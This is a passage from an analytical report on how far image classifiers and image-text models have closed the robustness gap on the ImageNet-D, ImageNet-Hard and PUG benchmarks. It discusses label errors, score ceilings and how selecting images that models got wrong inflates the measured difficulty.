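| Model | Date of test | Question | ImageNet-D score | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | March 2024 | Class names | 21.96% | 0% (starting point) |
| SigLIP | October 2024 | Correct class and SigLIP's own three top mistakes | About 64% | About 54% |
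| LLaVA with SigLIP and Llama 2 | October 2024 | Correct class and CLIP's three top mistakes | About 59% | No comparable starting score |
| AIMv2-L/14 | February 2025 | Class names | 41.92% | 26% |

With a ceiling of 90%, SigLIP would have closed 62% of the gap and AIMv2 29%. Either way, ImageNet-D still separated these image-text models easily. AIMv2, the newer model, scored 22 points lower than SigLIP, far more than chance or the known differences in set-up would explain.

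The rise from 22% to 64% doesn't show progress over time, because Google published SigLIP, which could have closed much of the gap, a year before ImageNet-D came out. SigLIP also had an advantage over the models it is compared with, because Zhang and colleagues filtered out images that OpenAI's CLIP models recognised. This would have lowered the scores of other CLIP models more than the score of a model trained on different data.

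The four-option tests also suggest that ImageNet-D's ceiling is probably high. When the three wrong classes were ResNet-50's top wrong predictions, SigLIP picked the intended class 97% of the time, which would be hard to explain if a large share of the pictures didn't show the intended object. An ambiguous picture could still look more like its label than like any of the three alternatives, though. The choice of wrong answers can also easily make a benchmark look saturated, since SigLIP scored 64% on the same pictures in another test.

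Results for the LLaVA models are harder to compare with those of the release models, since nobody gave the release models a four-option question. Tu and colleagues compared each LLaVA model with its own image network. With CLIP's mistakes as the wrong options, CLIP alone scored 14%, while a LLaVA model that combined the same network with the language model Vicuna scored about 54%. SigLIP alone scored 68%, and the best LLaVA model built on it scored 59%.

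Tu and colleagues speculate that a language model helps interpret a picture when the image network matches pictures to words poorly, and interferes when it matches them well. CLIP's large improvement may have a simpler explanation. The images and wrong options were chosen because CLIP had failed on them, so almost any change in how the system reached its answer would have helped.

The language model also made a considerable difference. With SigLIP as the image network and CLIP's mistakes as the wrong options, accuracy on backgrounds was 46% with Mistral, 59% with Vicuna and 62% with Llama 2. A low score from one multimodal model is therefore weak evidence that its image network fails to recognise the object.

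The search found no scores for the image-text models SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, or for multimodal models from the Qwen-VL, InternVL, GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Neither evaluation covers models fine-tuned for robustness. The search was incomplete, so results for some of these may exist. For multimodal language models answering the original two-option question, the latest scores found are from March 2024. Without newer scores, we can't tell whether the near-tie at 72% persisted or whether the set is still hard.

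If newer models score higher, training on generated images may be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on easier images from their own pipeline, its score rose from 8.6% to 27.9%.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, used a newer image generator, Z-Image, to make pictures of ten kinds of animal. A search procedure repeatedly varied the prompts and kept the wordings whose pictures a classifier most often got wrong, such as requests for green dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day. CLIP's accuracy fell to 38.25%, compared with 10% for guessing. SigLIP 2 was more robust than CLIP in nearly all of the paper's classification tests. It would therefore probably score well above CLIP on ImageNet-D, but results on ten kinds of animal can't show how close it would come to the ceiling on ImageNet-D's 113 kinds of object.

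## How far have they closed it on the hardest images collected from older benchmarks?

The best score found on ImageNet-Hard rose from 39.0% at its release in April 2023 to 42.2% in November 2026, closing about 5% of the distance to a perfect score. However, the later figure comes from a set of models that omits some strong ones. About a third of the benchmark's labels also appear to be wrong, so the highest achievable score is probably far below 100%.

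### Ruling out bad framing

Taesiri and colleagues suspected that image classifiers had improved mainly by learning where to look in a picture, and less by getting better at describing what is there. To test this, they showed six classifiers 324 versions of each picture, covering 36 zoom levels and nine positions. They set the zoom by resizing the picture so that its shorter side was between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and cropped a 224-by-224-pixel square around the centre of each cell. A picture counted as solvable if the classifier got at least one version right.

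By this measure AlexNet, a network from 2012, could solve 90% of ImageNet's photographs, compared with 56% with only the standard crop. CLIP ViT-L/14 could solve 98% of ImageNet-A, 93% of ObjectNet and 89% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. These figures overstate what the models can do, because with 324 attempts a model can easily get a picture right by luck. Failure on all 324 attempts is more informative, since bad framing is then an unlikely explanation. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures on which CLIP failed every time.

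Taesiri and colleagues also included distorted photographs. The original ImageNet-C crops each photograph before distorting it, which sometimes cuts out the object, so they applied its 19 distortions to uncropped photographs. They used six of the 19 on which CLIP did badly: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur.

Guo found that 30% of a random sample of 600 images from the finished ImageNet-Hard set were sketches and 13% came from ObjectNet. Just over half of the full set (5,890 images) comes from ImageNet photographs. Most of these are probably distorted copies, because CLIP solved 98.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, leaving only about 600 that could have qualified unaltered. Guo classed 4,551 as unaltered, but he compared thumbnails 32 pixels wide, which may not show light distortion. If most are distorted, nearly half of ImageNet-Hard tests noise, weather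 and blur, much as ImageNet-C did.

### Cleaning the labels

The selection produced 13,925 images. Taesiri and colleagues looked through them and removed 295 that nobody could classify, including an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". This left 13,630 images.

The first author then flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of them, and 38 others each judged 50 chosen at random. A flagged image stayed in the set if all three students in the first group accepted its label. It also stayed if two of them accepted it, at least one student in the second group had judged it, and everyone in that group who judged it accepted the label. This removed 2,280 images and left 11,350.

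Finally, they dropped 370 images from four pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "tub" and "bathtub", which left 10,980 images.

At most 853 of the final images went through the student review. The other 92% or more stayed in because the first author saw no reason to doubt their labels. For ImageNet images, the benchmark also accepts labels from ReaL, an earlier relabelling. But Guo found that 93% of the ones he could trace to a validation photograph still have only one accepted answer, their original label.

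### Scores at release

| Model | Input width (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | Gap at release (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 224 | 56.16% | 7.34% | 48.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 75.75% | 14.74% | 61.01 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 75.75% | 18.52% | 57.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 75.03% | 1.86% | 73.17 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 88.40% | 39.00% | 49.40 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 scored below AlexNet because its own failures determined which images were included in the benchmark. A version of the model that takes images 336 pixels wide scored only slightly higher, at 2.02%.

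AlexNet has a slightly smaller gap than EfficientNet-L2, although EfficientNet-L2 scored more than five times as high on ImageNet-Hard. AlexNet has less accuracy to lose because it does so badly on ordinary photographs. A small gap is therefore a sign of robustness only if accuracy on ordinary photographs is also high.

Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-type models that differ in size and training data. The very large ViT-bigG-14 scored highest, at 15.93%, but a much smaller ViT-L/14 trained on a dataset called DataComp scored 15.60%. ViT-L/14 scored about 9% when trained on LAION-400M and 10% when trained on the larger LAION-2B. Training data seems to have mattered about as much as a large increase in model size.

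Models that take larger images tended to do better. Among the EfficientNets, accuracy rose from 16.57% at 224 pixels to 23.20% at 600 and 39.00% at 800. But the 800-pixel model, EfficientNet-L2, is also much bigger than the other two and was trained on JFT, a huge Google image collection, so resolution may explain only part of its lead.

Guo's later tests suggest that high resolution isn't essential. Of the 103 classifiers he tested, Microsoft's BEiTv2-L did best on the ImageNet half of the benchmark. It takes images 224 pixels wide, and it beat several models that take images 384 to 512 pixels wide.

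Artificially sharpening the images didn't help either. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each one with GigaGAN, an image-generating model, then shrank it to the size each classifier needed. All 12 models they compared did worse, and EfficientNet-L2 fell from 39.00% to 28.42%. Photographs with more real detail might still help, because the detail an upscaler adds wasn't recorded by the camera.

### What EfficientNet-L2 got wrong

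For each of EfficientNet-L2's mistakes, Taesiri and colleagues gave the names of the predicted and correct classes to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which classified the pair as related or unrelated. It labeled 39.4% of the pairs as related, such as a bucket and a barrel, and 60.6% as unrelated, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle.

EfficientNet-L2 misclassified 61% of the images. It confused related classes on about 24% of the whole set and unrelated classes on about 37%. Even if every related answer were counted as correct, the model would score only about 63%.

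The 37% may overstate how many images the model badly misunderstood, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was given only the two names, not the picture. If a photograph shows a cloak beside a jigsaw puzzle and the benchmark accepts only "cloak", the correct answer "jigsaw puzzle" counts as an unrelated mistake. Guo's audit suggests that faulty labels explain many of the mistakes. For the five most accurate models he tested, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images whose labels human annotators or AI judges rejected.

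### How high could a score go?

Taesiri and colleagues estimated from a manual inspection that 14.7% of the labels are wrong. If every wrong label counts against a perfect recogniser, the highest achievable score is 85.3%, and EfficientNet-L2's 39.0% is about 46% of that.

This calculation assumes that the 14.7% estimate is accurate and that the other images are readable and have only one reasonable answer. Calling the result 46% of what a model can achieve also assumes that EfficientNet-L2 scored only on correctly labelled images. Guo's results cast doubt on the 14.7% estimate and on the assumption about EfficientNet-L2.

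For the ImageNet half, Guo traced 5,646 images back to the original photographs and used the new labels from Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators marked every noticeable object. In 32% of the images with a clear verdict, none of the benchmark's accepted answers matched any object the annotators marked.

For the sketches and the images from other sources, a volunteer checked 200 labels without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of those to be wrong. On control images with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one, so the true share of wrong labels may be higher. Guo's correction for those misses raises the estimate to 57%, with a range of 40% to 90%.

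Weighting the two halves by size gives 36% wrong labels for the whole benchmark, or 44% with the correction. The volunteer rejected 66% of the ObjectNet labels in a sample of only 32 images. The people who took those photographs knew what the objects were, so the labels may be right and the objects unrecognisable. If a photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify the object, it lowers the ceiling just as a wrong label would.

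Testing 324 versions of each picture made the label problem worse. Guo looked at ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in the standard crop. The model predicted the original label on at least one other version for 91% of the correctly labelled photographs but only 75% of the wrongly labelled ones. Wrongly labelled photographs were therefore nearly three times as likely to fail on every version and stay in the set.

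The table shows how much the estimate of progress depends on the ceiling. The last column compares Guo's best model with EfficientNet-L2.

| Wrong labels | Ceiling | 39.0% as a share of the ceiling | 42.2% as a share of the ceiling | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39% | 42% | 5% |
| 14.7% (Taesiri and colleagues) | 85.3% | 46% | 49% | 7% |
| 36% (Guo) | 64% | 61% | 66% | 13% |
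| 44% (Guo, with correction) | 56% | 70% | 75% | 19% |

As on ImageNet, a model can score above these ceilings by repeating the labellers' mistakes. The annotators found no object from any ImageNet class in 697 of the traced images, yet BEiTv2-L gave the accepted answer for 50.8% of them. The annotators may have overlooked some objects.

When Guo accepted only the objects that the annotators had found, which should make a score close to 100% possible, BEiTv2-L scored 65.3% on the 4,767 images that contain an ImageNet object, only one point above its 64.3% with the original labels. The model still fails on about a third of these images after the correction, so bad labels can't be the whole reason that ImageNet-Hard is difficult.

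### Later scores

Of Guo's 103 models, 67 were trained on ImageNet labels and 22 are image-text models, including Meta's Perception Encoder. The other 14 were trained first on very large image collections and then on ImageNet labels. Four of these are versions of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder (a network that learns to describe images without labels).

| Date | Model | Question and accepted answers | Score | Share of headroom closed |
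|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | EfficientNet-L2 | 1,000 classes, original answers | 39.0% | 0% (starting point) |
| November 2026 | Best of 103 classifiers | 1,000 classes, original answers | 42.2% | 5% to 19%, depending on the ceiling |
| November 2026 | Best of 103 classifiers | 1,000 classes, original and corrected answers | 55.5% | No comparable starting score |
| November 2026 | BEiTv2-L | ImageNet half only, original answers | 62.5% | No comparable starting score |

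For the ImageNet half, human annotators supplied the corrected answers behind the 55.5%. For the rest, the corrections came from two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted only when both models marked the original label wrong and chose the same replacement class.

The rise from 39.0% to 42.2% is nearly five standard errors, so it isn't sampling noise. But the two scores come from different models in different set-ups, and retesting an unchanged CLIP model on ImageNet-D changed its score by 3.5 points. The true improvement could therefore be close to zero.

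It could also be much larger. Guo excluded models from some sources, and his list contains neither EfficientNet-L2 nor SigLIP, the strongest image-text model found on ImageNet-D, so his best score is only a minimum for what models could achieve by late 2026. A higher score also doesn't have to come from a newer model, since Microsoft published BEiTv2 in 2022, before ImageNet-Hard existed.

The overall score also combines very different results on the two halves. BEiTv2-L got 62.5% on the ImageNet images with a clear verdict, but its overall score can't exceed 42.2%, so it must have scored 22% or less on the remaining images, which are mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs.

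Image-text models show the opposite pattern. Given their ordinary ImageNet scores, they did worse than expected on the ImageNet half but 6.5 points better on the other sources. A model that combined the strengths of both types could score much higher without improving on the hardest images in either half.

Some evidence suggests that progress has not stagnated. When Guo added the corrected answers, the best score rose by 13.3 points, but no model in the top ten moved by more than one place. If the leading models had been nearly tied, changing so many answers would probably have reordered them. Testing this properly would require the top models' individual scores.

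Other sources that might report later scores offer little. The ImageNet-Hard project page by Taesiri and colleagues still describes the earlier version with 11,350 images and gives a score of 2.30% for CLIP at 336 pixels. In May 2026 the leaderboard site Codesota listed the benchmark with no results. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) uses the benchmark only to check whether ResNet-50 networks trained on less data are still as accurate.

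The best individual score found for an image-text model is still the 15.93% from 2023. The search found no individual scores for DINOv2 or other self-supervised encoders, and no scores of any kind for multimodal language models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen-VL, so how hard these images are for them is unknown.

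## How far have they closed it on rendered scenes that change one factor at a time?

The best average score found on PUG: ImageNet is 43.2%, up from 42.4% for the best model tested when the set came out in August 2023. But the higher score comes from a paper published only three months later, so it doesn't show how today's models would do. The search found no later scores for the companion set PUG: SPAR, on which image-text models did little better than guessing.

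### Changing one thing at a time

The *PUG* team took 724 3D models of objects, covering 151 ImageNet classes, from the model-sharing site Sketchfab. They rendered 122 images of each object, for a total of 88,328. Only the background changes in 64 of the 122 images, only the texture in nine, only the light in seven and only the size in six. The other 36 change one angle, with six images each for turning, tilting and rolling the camera and six each for turning, tilting and rolling the object. The images that vary size, texture or angle all have a salt flat as the background, the plainest scene in the collection.

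This design helps to identify the cause of a failure. If a model recognises a toaster on the salt flat but not in a museum, the museum must be the reason, because the toaster and the angle are the same in both pictures. A mistake on ImageNet-D is harder to trace because Stable Diffusion draws a different backpack each time, so the cause may be the wheat field or that particular backpack. A pooled score is even less informative, since two models can get the same total while failing on different things.

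Changing one factor at a time can't reveal failures that need two changes at once, as with an upside-down toaster in a museum. The team also published no score for the objects with every setting at its default, so readers can't tell how much a change of texture lowers accuracy. Accuracy is lower than on ImageNet, but part of that difference comes from replacing photographs with renderings.

### Scores at release

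The table shows four of the models the team tested. Swin and ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and this version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M. The last row is the mean of the ten factor scores.

| What changes | ResNet-50 | Swin | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ImageNet photographs) | 81.5% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| Camera turned | 38.1% | 56.0% | 45.6% | 52.3% |
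| Camera tilted | 33.1% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Camera rolled | 26.9% | 41.8% | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Object turned | 38.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| Object tilted | 23.6% | 35.3% | 28.8% | 29.0% |
| Object rolled | 22.9% | 34.2% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Size | 35.7% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Texture | 27.0% | 40.1% | 35.0% | 41.1% |
| Background | 29.5% | 42.0% | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| Light | 13.6% | 19.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
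| Mean of the ten factors | 28.8% | 42.4% | 34.4% | 36.4% |

CLIP's gap at release was 22 points for size, 32 for texture, 40 for background and 69 for light. All four models scored 14 to 25 points lower on tilted and rolled objects than on objects turned around, perhaps because photographs show most things from several sides but nearly always upright.

Even on its easiest factor, CLIP scored 20 points below its ImageNet score. Some of that loss is probably unrelated to the factor. The team report that the quality of the Sketchfab objects varies a lot, and they didn't remove pictures in which something hides the object.

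To see whether the renderings themselves were the problem, the team checked how a ResNet-101 did on each class. It recognised every soccer ball but no submarines, shirts or loupes. In every other class it got at least one picture right, so the team assume that its failures there come from the changed factor. That assumption is generous, because the model got only about 1 locomotive picture in 320 right, which could be luck. The check also seems to cover only backgrounds, because the published percentages correspond to 192, 256 or 320 pictures per class, which is 64 backgrounds times three, four or five objects.

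### Can people read the light images?

The light scores are so low that the objects may not be visible. The team describe this factor as seven light intensities, but they list seven colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. These pictures also use an environment called "Opera" instead of the salt flat. The low scores could therefore come from the colour, the scene or both.

White light accounts for one picture in seven, so CLIP's 4.3% means it recognised at most 30% of the objects under white light, even if it failed on every coloured picture. That maximum is close to its 33.0% average across the 64 backgrounds. CLIP may therefore do about as well on this scene as on others under white light and fail almost completely under coloured light, or it may do poorly on the scene in any light.

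Swin's 19.1% is more than one seventh, so Swin must have recognised some objects under coloured light, which means at least some of those pictures are readable. The number is unknown because the search found no human accuracy figures for the light images or any other part of the set.

Unreadable images in the light factor can't explain most of the difficulty. Even if nobody could identify any object in them, the highest possible ten-factor mean would still be about 90%, more than twice the best score at release.

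### Later scores

In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) tested nine supervised networks and six CLIP models of various sizes on the same ten factors. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B appears in both studies. It averaged 33.7% in the release results and 32.9% in the later ones, so the two set-ups seem to agree closely.

| Date | Model | ImageNet | PUG: ImageNet, ten-factor mean |
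|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Swin | 83.6% | 42.4% |
| August 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 72.8% | 36.4% |
| November 2023 | Supervised ViT-H/14 | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| November 2023 | CLIP ConvNeXt-Huge (LAION-2B) | 78.6% | 43.2% |

The best later model closed about 1% of the gap between Swin's score and an assumed ceiling of 100%. It closed 11% of the gap between that ceiling and the score of the best image-text model at the benchmark's release. Neither figure is strong evidence of how fast models are improving, because Vishniakov and colleagues were comparing existing types of model, not trying to set a record.

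A larger evaluation, *UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, August 2024), tested 59 image-text models on 53 benchmarks, including PUG: ImageNet. The models averaged 55.0% on object recognition, and the best, CLIPA ViT-G/14, scored 71.1%. These averages combine PUG: ImageNet with 22 other tests, such as handwritten digits, flowers and ImageNet itself, so they don't show how any model did on the rendered images. The individual scores may be available in the released code, which includes comparisons of all the models.

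The search found no individual PUG: ImageNet scores for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, or for any multimodal language model.

A newer image-text model isn't necessarily more robust to changes in an image. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) altered images from six fields, including medical scans, street scenes and food, in ways likely to occur in each field. One of their measures was how often a model changed its answer. CLIP was the most robust overall, although SigLIP is newer and did better in some fields. SigLIP's large lead on ImageNet-D therefore doesn't show how it would do on PUG: ImageNet.

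### Does a better ImageNet score help?

*PUG* found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any of the ten factors. If that is right, general progress in image recognition won't carry over to these factors, and the benchmark should saturate slowly.

However, the test could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for a rolled camera, and the published p-values are consistent with a sample of only nine models. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

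They also mixed different types of model, which can hide a trend that is strong within each type. Across the 15 models that Vishniakov and colleagues tested, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the PUG: ImageNet average is only about 0.25, but it is 0.96 among the nine supervised networks and also 0.96 among the six CLIP models. The overall correlation is low because the CLIP models score about 12 points lower than the supervised ones on ImageNet but slightly higher on the rendered scenes.

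Within a type of model, higher ImageNet accuracy usually came with higher accuracy on the renderings. Among the CLIP models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.25 more points on PUG: ImageNet. That weakens the case for slow saturation, but it doesn't imply that the set will saturate soon. If the trend continued, a CLIP model that scored 85% on ImageNet would reach only about 49% on PUG: ImageNet.

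Higher ImageNet accuracy does not always come with a higher PUG: ImageNet average. In the benchmark's release results, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 2.5 points higher on ImageNet when trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, but 2.7 points lower on PUG: ImageNet. The discrepancy is larger for Swin, which scored at least five points higher on PUG: ImageNet than each of the nine supervised networks that Vishniakov and colleagues tested, although seven of them did better on ImageNet. The strong correlations come from a few model families whose members differ mainly in size, and they may not hold for models with a different design or training method.

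### Left, right, red and blue

PUG: SPAR instead tests whether a model can match each image to the right caption. Its 43,560 images show up to two animals in one of ten environments. The captions start with the environment alone, then add the animal, its position, a second animal and finally colours or materials. These stages can show, for example, that a model recognises an elephant and a camel but can't tell which is on the left.

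In the hardest version, a model chooses between two captions that differ only in the detail being tested, such as "left" or "right", so guessing would score 50%.

| What the two captions differ on | Lowest of 10 models | Highest of 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| One animal, left or right | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| One animal, bottom or top | 50.5% | 66.9% |
| Two animals, left and right swapped | 53.2% | 56.2% |
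| Two animals, bottom and top swapped | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| Two animals, blue and red swapped | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Two animals, grass and stone swapped | 49.9% | 57.3% |

The best result, 66.9%, is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Identifying single animals was much easier. The best model got 94% right when the salt flat was the only background, and 78% across all ten environments. *PUG* interprets this drop as a sign that the models are not robust to changes in background. Part of the drop may simply come from having more captions to choose from, since the test with all ten environments had 320, one for every pairing of an animal and an environment.

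Training CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 250,000 more rendered images, with captions describing positions, colours and materials, raised its average on ARO, an older test of the same abilities, from 57.3% to 65.4%. The training barely changed its left-or-right score on PUG: SPAR, which went from 49.8% to 50.8% for one animal and from 54.4% to 54.2% for two. Many ARO questions can be answered without the picture because the wrong caption describes something absurd, such as grass eating a horse, so the training may have taught CLIP more about plausible captions than about position.

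Larger models probably wouldn't have helped much either. Al-Tahan and colleagues ran other tests of relations between objects, though not PUG: SPAR. On most types of benchmark, models with 1 billion parameters scored 17.4% higher than models with 86 million, but on relations and reasoning they scored only 3.4% higher. The best model on relations was NegCLIP, a small model trained partly on captions with the words swapped around. Image-text models may well saturate PUG: SPAR more slowly than PUG: ImageNet, unless developers train them specifically to recognize relations between objects.

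The search found no PUG: SPAR scores for multimodal language models.

### Which factors are improving fastest?

No later results for the individual factors turned up, so there is no direct measure of how fast each one is being solved. A rough substitute is to compare two CLIP models in the release results, the small ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, which were trained on the same 400 million images. The factors on which the larger model gains most seem likeliest to be solved first as models improve in general.

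| What changes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40.1% | 50.6% | 18% |
| Camera turned | 41.7% | 52.3% | 18% |
| Object turned | 41.6% | 51.8% | 17% |
| Camera rolled | 22.1% | 35.7% | 17% |
| Camera tilted | 30.2% | 39.8% | 14% |
| Background | 24.4% | 33.0% | 11% |
| Texture | 34.4% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Object rolled | 20.9% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Object tilted | 23.8% | 29.0% | 7% |
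| Light | 5.7% | 4.3% | None |

The larger model improved most on size and on turned cameras and objects, less on tipped-over objects, and not at all on lighting. These results compare only one pair of models, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Later tests of multimodal language models show which changes still caused problems, although these tests use different pictures and questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) alters the pictures in two existing question sets in 49 ways. Its main comparison covers nine models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On unaltered pictures from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, these models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. With no picture, they still answered about 40% correctly, because the wording of a question often hints at the answer.

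Heavily darkening the pictures lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, or about 14 of the 869 questions. A mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than all but three of the 42 other changes did at their strongest settings. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the pictures. For the model that lost the most, this was about 70% of the accuracy it gained from seeing the pictures.

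Upside-down pictures, then, were still a problem in 2026, which fits the low scores on tipped-over objects in PUG: ImageNet. *MAPS* (2026), a newer rendered set, adds some support, because camera settings predicted errors better than any other scene feature among its models, all of which were trained only on ImageNet.

The evidence on light is mixed. Saxena and colleagues' models did well on darkened images, but darkening an image is different from adding coloured light. Inverting the colours, which is perhaps closer to coloured light, lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points. *SNAP* (2025) uses real photographs taken with controlled camera settings and lighting, and models did much worse on its under- and overexposed pictures. Bad exposure may do more damage because it can destroy detail that darkening a finished picture partly preserves. Only two of the models tested on SNAP, both of them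 CLIP models, came close to their ImageNet accuracy.

Texture looks harder in photographs than in PUG: ImageNet. Vishniakov and colleagues also used ImageNet-X, which labels what is unusual about each ImageNet photograph. All four of their main models had their highest relative error rate on photographs of objects with unusual textures. In PUG: ImageNet, one of the nine textures is the object's own and several others are plain colours, so its texture score may understate how difficult unusual textures are.

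*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of multimodal models under these particular changes, but its results are hard to interpret. The 21 models had to name an object from 90 classes as its position, size, orientation or surroundings varied. GPT-4o scored between 27% and 32% on all four, and 17 of the other models scored below 10% when the position varied. Accuracy fell steeply as objects shrank, then levelled off at a low level once they filled about 1% of the image.

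For 13 of the 21 models, though, the published scores for orientation and surroundings match to the decimal, both on naming objects and on a second task, reading the direction of an arrow. Two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, have the same accuracy in all eight columns. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree this often, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the factors.

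A model may also score low on this test even when the information it extracts from the image is enough to identify the object. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image information that Qwen2-VL passes to its language model, and the classifier identified the object 65.9% of the time. Qwen2-VL's own answers were right between 6% and 18% of the time. If the pictures were comparable, most of the loss happened after the model encoded the image, either in producing an answer or in how the test scored it.

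## How much of the gap at release came from choosing images that certain models got wrong?

Selecting images that models got wrong probably accounts for most of ImageNet-D's gap at release. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored higher on the generated pictures than on ordinary ImageNet photographs until Zhang and colleagues discarded every picture that at least one of their surrogate models recognised. PUG: ImageNet includes renderings whether or not models recognised them, so none of its gap comes from this kind of selection. Images that several models get wrong may still be hard for legitimate reasons, but selecting for them changes what a later rise in scores means.

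### What selection does to a score

A model scores zero on a test set made entirely of images it got wrong, however accurate it is on other images. Other models score low on that set only if they get many of the same images wrong.

Suppose that models A and B each misclassify a share e of a large pool of images. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The chance that both fail on an image is

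P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Here e² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from the models' tendency to fail on the same images. Dividing by e, the chance that A fails, gives

P(B wrong, given that A is wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

B's score on A's mistakes is therefore (1 − e)(1 − ρ).

If e is 0.05, both models score 95% on the full pool. With ρ = 0.77, B scores about 22% on the images A got wrong, much like the CLIP models tested on ImageNet-D at release. A newer model that also scores 95% on the pool, but whose errors correlate with A's at only 0.40, scores 57% on those images. On a leaderboard this would look like 35 points of progress, although the newer model is no more accurate on the full pool.

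This illustration uses a single selecting model, whereas ImageNet-D used four, and nobody has published ρ for its image pool. Still, by the same formula, a model no more accurate than A would score about 64%, as SigLIP later did, if ρ were 0.33. So we can't conclude from that score alone that SigLIP is better than CLIP at recognising generated objects.

### ImageNet-D before and after selection

Zhang and colleagues report a score on the unselected pool for only one model, CLIP ViT-L/14, which got 94% to 96%, so the scores of other models have to be guessed. Selection very likely explains all of CLIP ViT-B/16's gap. This model scored 68% on ImageNet, and unusual scenes could explain part of the gap only if it scored lower than that on the unselected pool, at least 26 points behind ViT-L/14. It was only 7 points behind on ImageNet and 12 behind on ObjectNet. The supervised networks are harder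 to judge. ResNet-101 scored 35 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which suggests that unusual scenes might have lowered its accuracy somewhat even without selection.

On ImageNet-Hard too, part of ResNet-50's large gap came from the source images themselves. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, the model recognised only 23% of the sketches and 36% of the ObjectNet photographs before any selection.

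Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates from one to eight and tested three models not used in the selection: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. All three scored lower as the number of surrogates rose, but the decline slowed after four, the number used for the final set.

The eight candidate surrogates were five OpenAI CLIP models and three ordinary supervised networks, so the decline in scores may have slowed because each extra model resembled one already in use. If so, a different kind of surrogate could have lowered the scores further. Alternatively, four surrogates may be enough to find the images that are hard for models in general.

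### Ordinary photographs selected the same way

The most telling experiment applied the same selection to ImageNet's own photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet photographs that the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images are about as good as photographs at exposing failures in new models. The table supports this, but it also shows that selection alone, with no diffusion model or deliberately odd backgrounds, produced gaps of 57, 38 and 24 points, all larger than the same models' gaps on ImageNet-D.

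Wrong labels probably explain some of the photographs' extra difficulty, since people checked ImageNet-D's pictures after the selection. When Guo applied the same selection rule to ImageNet, 41% of the selected photographs had wrong labels. If CLIP ViT-B/16 never matched a wrong label, its 11% accuracy would rise to 19% on the correctly labelled photographs, close to its accuracy on ImageNet-D. This correction is rough because Zhang and colleagues may have used fewer classes than Guo did.

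### The case that the difficulty is real

Models other than the four used to select ImageNet-D's images also did poorly on it, which suggests that its difficulty doesn't merely reflect those four models' quirks. None of the 17 supervised networks tested at release scored above 15%, and even the best multimodal language model lost 14 points.

In a larger test with photographs, Guo selected ImageNet images that many of 66 supervised networks got wrong, then tested 36 image-text and large-scale pretrained models on them. These models averaged 79% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set.

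| Supervised networks that had to fail | Images selected | Mean score of the 36 other models | Images with confirmed labels | Mean score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 22% | 444 | 44% |
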